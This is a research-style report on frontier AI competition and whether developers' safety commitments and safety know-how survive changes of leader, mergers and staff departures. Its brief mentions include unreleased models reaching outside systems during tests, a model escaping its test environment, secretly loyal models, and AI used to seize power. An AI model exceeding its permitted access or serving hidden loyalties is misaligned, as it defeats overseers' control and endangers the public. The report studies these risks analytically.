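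In the racing model's terms, the clause is a promise to act as if enmity were low. A team that would be happy to see a careful rival succeed has no reason to neglect safety to beat it. Keeping that promise would also reduce the number of competing teams. But OpenAI itself would have decided whether a rival was careful enough and how close it was to AGI, a term people define in different ways. If OpenAI had wanted to keep competing, it could have found a reason to do so.

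The clause remained in place after OpenAI converted into a more conventional company in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, lists it in its *November update* as preserved along with the rest of the Charter.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's commitment to step aside still holds, and relying on it now would be unwise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include the commitment. In the nearest passage, Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews reported this as the end of the commitment. Altman doesn't expressly withdraw it or explain its absence, although he promises openness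 about when, how and why the company's principles change. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda named the same five principles as the guide for the company's work (OpenAI, 2026).

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It had few serious rivals then, and it gave up little by making the promise. It dropped the promise from its principles at an unfortunate time, the same year that Anthropic, which would be an obvious candidate for such a project, passed it in revenue.

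Altman has given a different reason to avoid a single winner. He wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that nobody should have the ring. If OpenAI stepped aside for Anthropic, there would be one fewer company to stop Anthropic from gaining that power.

### When a lead lasts too long

A lead large enough to let a developer slow down safely may also let it do as it likes. Forethought examined the extreme case, in which all Western development of AGI happens in a single project close to the US government. Such a project would have no Western competitor to race against, and one security system might be easier to defend than several. But the project would also be a more attractive target for spies, and China might respond by concentrating its own efforts and speeding up.

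Forethought's main concern is that a single project could concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to stay in business, so others can use them, but a single project could keep its best system for itself. With no comparable developer outside the project, few people would have the skill to examine its models or a commercial reason to expose abuses. If someone inside secretly trained a model to be loyal to that person, outsiders would be less likely to find out. At worst, a small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could use it to seize control of the country.

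The government could reduce these dangers by requiring the project to let other companies adapt and resell its models, limiting its political spending, or forcing it to publish its risk analyses. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition, because a project with enough power could get them changed. It concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very uncertain. It also thinks that regulation could control much of the harmful racing between Western companies, and that companies sometimes compete to be safer, for instance by looking for flaws in each other's models. If regulation proved weak and companies mostly cut corners on safety, the case for a single project would be stronger.

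A private company that stayed in front for years wouldn't automatically have the government's backing, and it would still have rivals. How well they could restrain it would depend on how far behind they were. A competitor three months behind can sell a similar product and understand what the leader's models can do, while one several years behind may be able to do neither. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme possibility that AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI turns into a world government in practice.

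Turnover makes it harder for a leading company to entrench itself, because the company may lose its advantage before it can do so. A company that expects to be second next year also has a reason to support rules that would bind whoever is first.

The two worries partly concern different kinds of lead. A developer needs a lead of some months to slow down for safety, but dominance requires a lead that is much larger or lasts for years. In principle, the leader could be four months ahead, spend that time on safety and then lose first place, without anyone gaining lasting control. That becomes harder if AI speeds up AI research, because four months could then be enough for a decisive advantage in capability, and Plan C would require the leader to stop when it had the most power.

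Turnover is also a limited check on companies' power when the same three take turns leading. Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, warns that one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AI's values in private. Competition among three companies may stop any one from dominating the other two, but it doesn't give the public a say in those choices.

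## Do safety commitments hold when a developer falls behind, merges or is overtaken?

Frontier developers rarely withdraw a safety commitment altogether. They are more likely to keep the general promise and rewrite the part that would disadvantage them most in a close race, usually the promise to stop. Some commitments are pledges that many companies signed together at a government's request, while others are in each company's own safety framework, which it can change alone.

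### Who signed and who leads now

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and publish reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

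At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed, in the UK government's words, to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". They also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. More companies joined that month, bringing the total on the UK government's list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to 20.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. None of these commits a company to hold back a dangerous model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*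 (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The table shows which of the leading developers of December 2026 signed each pledge. The chipmaker Nvidia was the sixth company to sign the 2026 accord.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
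| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (then called Zhipu) | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all among the top seven developers on the ECI in August 2026, with Moonshot third. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024.

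Several companies that signed early safety commitments no longer compete for the lead. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Mistral, which signed in Seoul, has fallen far behind. Stability AI, Cohere and IBM, which made the White House commitments in September 2023, aren't near the frontier. The early commitments still cover every company that has held first place on the ECI, but not some of the companies most likely to challenge for it.

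The White House commitments may not apply to a signatory that falls behind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the text. The July 2023 version covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, this version covers every leading model today. If it means the day of each release, a company in second place wouldn't have to test a model that only matched the leader's. The September 2023 version avoids this problem because it covers any model that beats the company's own previous best.

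### How competitors got into the frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did, but from October 2024 the policy included a clause saying Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy always allowed for revision if rivals didn't make similar commitments.

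In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added clauses that let their safeguards depend on what other developers do. In the February version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind called some safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In the April version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

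Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

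The argument is strongest for misuse and weaker for accidents inside a company. Guarding Claude against criminals achieves little if they can get the same help from a competitor's model. But if two careless developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If one of them cuts its own risk to 1%, that combined chance falls to about 6%, even though the other hasn't changed.

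Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it.

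The UK government's summary of the Seoul commitments includes no exception for competition, and Anthropic is still listed among the companies that made them. It is hard to see how a company could fully honor them while saying that it can't commit to strong safeguards unilaterally.

Outside reviewers disagree about how much the change matters. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or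 eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached its policy's threshold for automated research. The threshold is met when AI capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the difference, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

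*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said it had done so, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

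Reaching the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development has clearly milder consequences under Anthropic's current policy than under version 2.2. In the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy such a model without the required safeguards. The two thresholds aren't identical, because the old one concerned what a particular model could do. Anthropic now plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, pursue ambitious security research, test Claude systematically for bad behavior, and publish reports that outsiders review. Security strong enough to stop most attacks by leading state hackers is only a recommendation for the industry.

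The threshold also doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI is level with Anthropic on the ECI, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still makes a kind of unconditional promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But he gives no test for that belief, and he considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

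Developers in a race seem to find it easier to keep promises to build something useful than promises to wait. Anthropic has met some of its new goals early. It had set a deadline of January 2027 to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal on 6 October 2026, using an automated system tested on its safeguards against biological weapons.

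### Stated reasons and likely reasons

Companies explain their revisions in writing, but their explanations may be incomplete. The table compares the reasons they gave for four changes with other circumstances at the time. The last column is inference, and no document shows that these circumstances caused the changes.

| Change | Reason the developer gave | What else may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
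| March 2025: Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for each safety level before it builds models at the level below | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so the rule added needless complexity | Two months later, Anthropic introduced its next level of safeguards |
| May 2025: Anthropic excludes skilled insiders from the threats its security standard must withstand | Such insiders matter little for the dangers in question | Claude Opus 4, the first model released under the standard, came out eight days later |
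| February 2026: Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to stop | One company's pause could leave less careful companies in front | OpenAI was about five points ahead on the ECI |
| August 2026: OpenAI starts rewriting its safety rules | The old rules were out of date, and a model had reached outside systems during a test | Several developers had reported similar incidents, and public concern was growing |

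Companies sometimes revise a commitment after failing to meet it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and another set lacked the required safety margin. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic reasonably argued that rushing tests made them worse. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad rule or dropping an inconvenient one, because the new text looks the same in both cases.

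Competition can also delay a promised disclosure without any change to the rules. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave it first place on the ECI for the first time. Google didn't publish a safety report with the model, and said that the release was experimental. TechCrunch reported in April that the safety report had come out about three weeks after the release. By then OpenAI's o3 had taken the lead, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had no published safety report during the whole time it ranked first.

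### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's rules became stricter in some respects in 2026, even though Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue. In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for anything the company does beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). According to the new framework, the two can define catastrophic risk differently.

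In August an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and announced it would rewrite its safety rules. After another research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

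In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the controls it had since introduced. It no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training, and it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It must review a model before employees may use it and again before release. It has also started writing safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

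These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, since OpenAI stopped while its closest rival was level with it. But they sacrificed little progress, since 11 days amount to less than half a point at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. OpenAI was also responding to failures that had already happened. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In a policy statement, OpenAI has since said it would help work out when AI development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". It made that offer as part of an international approach, so it isn't a promise to stop alone for months.

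### When a developer changes hands

Google combined its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, before any of the commitments described above existed, so the merged laboratory had few earlier promises about frontier AI to keep. Google made the White House commitments three months later and signed further commitments in Seoul, and Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024.

An older promise about military use didn't last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained an agreement that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed that pledge in February 2025. In the announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, the company gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as part of its reasoning and argued that democracies should lead. The merger probably wasn't the cause, since developers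 that hadn't merged changed course too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta alongside Google DeepMind when it describes the industry's turn to military work.

A promise can also depend on a separation that a company's owner later removes, as happened at DeepMind. In 2016 DeepMind was processing British patients' records for a hospital app and said it would never connect the data to Google accounts or services. Two years later Google, its owner, took over the health team. Google said the hospitals still controlled the data, but it closed the independent panel that had been reviewing the team's work.

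Inflection and Microsoft both signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, a deal that British competition authorities later treated as a merger. The staff's new employer had therefore made the same promises as their old one. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, but Inflection apparently never did. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories, and Inflection wasn't among them. This mattered little for safety because Inflection no longer had the staff to build a frontier model, but it shows that a company can remain a signatory after losing the people who would have carried out its promises.

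SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI had signed the safety commitments made in Seoul, but its record was already poor before the acquisition. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, and finished in August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

The company has made more commitments since the purchase. In May 2026 it agreed to let the US government test its models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Musk also signed the September accord. Mascellino lists him as representing xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) says he represented SpaceX. The difference could matter if SpaceX moved its AI work to another unit. The Seoul list doesn't clarify which company is committed either,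 because the UK government last updated it a year before the purchase.

The purchase is also a poor test of how a new owner behaves, because Musk controlled both companies. It changed where the money came from more than who made the decisions. None of the three cases involved a frontier developer passing to an owner that openly cared less about safety, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if one did.

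### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues tested whether 16 companies had kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reported its safety tests, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

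The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) All the companies had promised to help citizens understand AI, but none showed that it had done so.

The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Inflection scored 37%, 30 points below the next lowest of the original seven. That fits the idea that compliance suffers when a developer stops competing at the frontier. But four companies from the second group also scored 37%, and none of them had lost most of its staff, as Inflection had. Inflection also passed a question that OpenAI failed, on whether the company gave its trust and safety team real resources or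 authority.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Most of the commitments didn't require disclosure, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of the current leaders. Its reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They give letter grades from A+ to F and convert them to points, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. The next table shows the July 2026 grades beside the earlier ones and the White House scores.

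| Developer | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Didn't sign | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Didn't sign | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Didn't sign | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Didn't sign | D | F (0.47) |
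| Mistral | Didn't sign | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The three companies that have led the ECI since 2023 also have the three best safety grades. That is reassuring about the changes of leader so far, which were all between these three, but the next leader might be a different company. If Meta or xAI took first place with its present practices, the most capable model would belong to a company with much lower grades. Moonshot isn't in the index that assigns the grades.

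Falling behind doesn't reliably lower a company's grade. OpenAI's grade fell between the two editions, although it led the ECI for most of that time. Meta's rose as it recovered from Llama 4. xAI's fell to an F after SpaceX bought it, but DeepSeek's fell just as far without changing owners. Some of xAI's troubles also predated the purchase, including the January 2026 scandal over Grok's sexualized images of real people.

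The grades depend on the reviewers' judgment and on what companies publish, so small changes mean little. It is more worrying that no company scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, the area closest to the promises that developers have been weakening.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have longer records of voluntary promises and changes of owner. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies created Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental code. Their trade association required members to adopt the code but had no effective penalty for those that ignored it.

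Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the code's effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). They compared companies that had joined with similar companies that hadn't, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for how dangerous each chemical was. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that the code raised toxic air pollution from members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it.

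One explanation is that membership protected a company's reputation whether or not it reduced its emissions. AI pledges could have the same effect, because signatures are public but most of the promised work is not. The researchers could use the emissions reports that the law required from chemical companies. Wang and colleagues had no such data, because nobody collects comparable figures on dangerous behavior by AI models. The comparison is limited because pollution mostly harms other people, whereas a developer whose model hacks outside systems or deceives its users may quickly lose customers.

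The evidence from nuclear power is more hopeful. From 1999, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, and critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. For example, if yearly incidents fell by five at the sold reactors and by three at the others, this method would attribute a reduction of two to the sale.

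Hausman found that safety didn't deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved. Her measures included workers' exposure to radiation, fires, and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. The reactors also produced more electricity. These results make sense together because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after a safety problem, and the new owners, unlike the regulated utilities, bore the full cost of a shutdown.

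A change of owner therefore needn't weaken safety if the new owner loses money when something goes wrong. But the reactors' new owners also needed a license from the federal nuclear regulator, which kept its own inspectors at every plant. A company that buys an AI developer needs no comparable license and has no resident inspectors. Hausman's measures also can't show whether the risk of a rare catastrophe changed, because no reactor in the study had a catastrophe.

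### Promises that survive a sale

One US precedent suggests that a buyer can be bound by the promises of a company it acquires. Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014. WhatsApp had promised its users strict privacy, while Facebook made its money from advertising based on personal data. That April the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, wrote to both companies that "regardless of the acquisition, WhatsApp must continue to honor these promises to consumers".

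The FTC warned that if WhatsApp broke the promises after the sale, both companies could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The companies would need users' explicit consent to change how they used data they had already collected. For data they collected later, the FTC only recommended letting users opt out. A buyer can therefore change a promise more easily for the future than for people who have already relied on it.

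The warning letter did not stop WhatsApp from changing its practices. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having the data used for advertisements. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million the following year for misleading it about the technology during the merger review, not for breaking a promise to users.

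The FTC's position would be most useful where an AI developer has promised its customers something specific, such as not to train models on their private conversations. A promise to pause training at a dangerous threshold is harder to enforce this way, because it is made to the general public and few customers choose a chatbot because of it. Developers also reserve the right to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. A new owner that controlled the board could remove the most important promises while following this procedure.

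## Does safety knowledge pass from one leading developer to the next?

A new leader can quickly copy a rival's safety policy, but carrying it out requires people who know how to test a dangerous model and can recognize misleading results. The table divides this knowledge into four kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How it reaches another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A paper on training models to refuse dangerous requests | Anyone can read it, but using it takes skill and computing power |
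| Internal tools and test sets | Software that watches AI agents for misbehavior, or secret exam questions about biological weapons | The owner shares them, or the other company builds its own |
| Records of past incidents | An account of how a model got out of its test environment | The company decides how much to disclose |
| Tacit judgment | A sense that a test result is too good to be true | Slowly, through people who work together or change jobs |

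### What bomb designers couldn't write down

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons because, although the physics is in textbooks, much of the design skill exists only in people. They interviewed designers at the American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore, and studied how other countries had built their first bombs.

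By the 1980s, nuclear weapon designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. Sometimes a program predicted a test result correctly and the designers didn't know why, so they had to judge where it might fail. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a newcomer with a physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

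In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Fuchs's material let them try fewer approaches at once, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

Livermore, founded in 1952, is a closer parallel to a new AI developer. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and the first didn't knock down its test tower. The laboratory had no successful test until 1955, partly because it had chosen a new design instead of copying a proven one.

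This evidence is less clear than it looks. Some of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much depended on their judgment. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium rather than designing the bomb. Britain took about five years even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which suggests that a capable newcomer can recreate the missing skills.

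AI safety knowledge should be easier to pass on than bomb design. A training method is mostly software and data, which a company can copy perfectly and try out many times. Some tacit knowledge is also unwritten only because nobody has taken the trouble to write it down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition from Spinardi and MacKenzie that covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made explicit. AI agents leave detailed logs of their experiments, so a developer that uses agents has more of its work on record than Livermore did, but those logs stay inside the company.

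### How fast an organization forgets

A company can lose know-how even if it keeps all its documents. The economist Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied how much labor Lockheed needed to build each of its L-1011 airliners. Workers normally get faster with practice. Lockheed's did at first, but the hours per plane rose again after the company cut production in the 1970s. Benkard explained this by treating experience as a stock that shrinks unless the company keeps building:

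experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

At a loss of about 4% a month, a factory that stopped production for a year would keep 61% of its experience, and one that built two planes a month would never accumulate more than 50 planes' worth. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the plane helped only partly with the next.

Other evidence from the same industry suggests less forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. The two results are compatible if companies forget because workers leave for good. Managers and supervisors kept working during the strikes, and the strikers came back afterwards, whereas a company that lays people off may never get them back.

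Even public knowledge becomes less useful when the organization behind it disappears. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, counted how often other firms cited disk-drive makers' patents before and after the makers left the industry. Citations to an average patent fell by about 9% after its maker left, even though anyone could still read it, so the text alone was not enough.

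The drop in citations was larger for older firms, for inventions that built on a firm's own earlier work, and for inventions by large teams. Each additional inventor on a patent was associated with 3.4% more citations while the firm was active and 1.6% fewer after it left. Other companies may have stopped citing some patents because a defunct firm was less likely to sue, but that wouldn't explain why team size mattered. Hoetker and Agarwal think the working firm had served as an example that others could watch and learn from.

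By analogy, most of a developer's published safety research would remain useful if the company collapsed. Work such as a system for monitoring AI agents would be most at risk if it depended on a large team and on tools that team had already built.

### What founders take with them

Employees who leave to start their own company can take much of their former employer's know-how with them. Agarwal et al. (2004) followed the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. About a quarter of the new entrants (40 companies) were spin-outs, whose founders had worked for an existing disk-drive maker within the previous year. They scored each company on how much data its drives stored per square inch, compared with the best drives of the same size. A company that matched the best in every size it made scored 1.

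Only four of the 40 spin-outs started with a lower score than their parent company. The spin-outs also survived better than other entrants, including those backed by an established firm. A third of the spin-outs from companies that had pioneered a new disk size became pioneers themselves, compared with 7% of the other spin-outs.

Founders give a spin-out a good start, but the inheritance was weaker in the long run, so the company has to keep learning. Agarwal et al. estimate that a spin-out whose parent scored 1 instead of 0.5 would itself score only about 0.08 higher over its lifetime.

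Spin-offs also tend to continue their parents' work. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, found that laser companies founded by a laser maker's employees usually began with a type of laser that their old employer made. In later work on Detroit's car industry, Klepper traced many spin-offs to disagreements inside the parent company. Agarwal, Audretsch and Sarkar (2007) draw on this literature to argue that companies are especially likely to produce new competitors when they underuse the knowledge they create.

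Anthropic fits this pattern well. Its founders were former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had co-written a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, and Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In early 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic published papers within weeks of each other on training language models with human feedback. Both companies had the method because some of the people who understood it had stayed at OpenAI while others had moved to Anthropic.

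Interpretability research moved more decisively from OpenAI to Anthropic, where Olah continued his work and which became the best-known developer in the field. OpenAI later rebuilt its own research, and by 2024 it was publishing on some of the same techniques as Anthropic. It could recover partly by reading what its former employees published.

### Where the Superalignment team went

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", the kind of disagreement Klepper described.

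The team's knowledge went in several directions:

- Leike joined Anthropic that month and announced a team to work on largely the same problems, including how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model.
- Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed a month earlier, started an investment fund.
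- John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment research after Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He left after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

Leike's research program therefore reached a company that later took the lead. But he arrived without the team, its code or its unpublished results, and the disk-drive patents suggest that most of the loss would come from leaving these behind. OpenAI kept the documents and many of the researchers but lost both leaders at once, which is riskier than a strike in which the managers stay.

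Staff can also return to a developer they left. In January 2026 three senior people at Thinking Machines, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI. People move between the leading American developers so often that any of them can probably hire someone who has seen a competitor's safety work from the inside.

### Staff who leave before they have learned the job

The best public numbers on staff movement cover engineers in general rather than safety staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Know-how was therefore flowing mostly towards Anthropic, which took first place on the ECI the following year, although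 successful companies also attract more applicants.

SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's hires and 67% of OpenAI's were still at the company after two years. If people kept leaving at the same rate, 57% of Anthropic's hires and 37% of OpenAI's would remain after five years, which is how long a weapons designer took to become useful. AI researchers may need less time, especially because their field changes so fast that old experience loses value. Even so, few people at either company can have seen many generations of models through safety testing.

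David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That was long enough to make him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, he wrote in an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Careers there are short partly because OpenAI has grown so quickly. His successor can read all 12 reports but may have to work out alone which tests gave misleading results and which warnings turned out to matter.

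Robinson made some of his judgment public in his essay. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. A competitor could learn from that warning, but wouldn't learn from it how to run a better test.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked on training models there and at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He posted accusations that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). If so, some of the knowledge a future leader will need can't be passed on because nobody has it.

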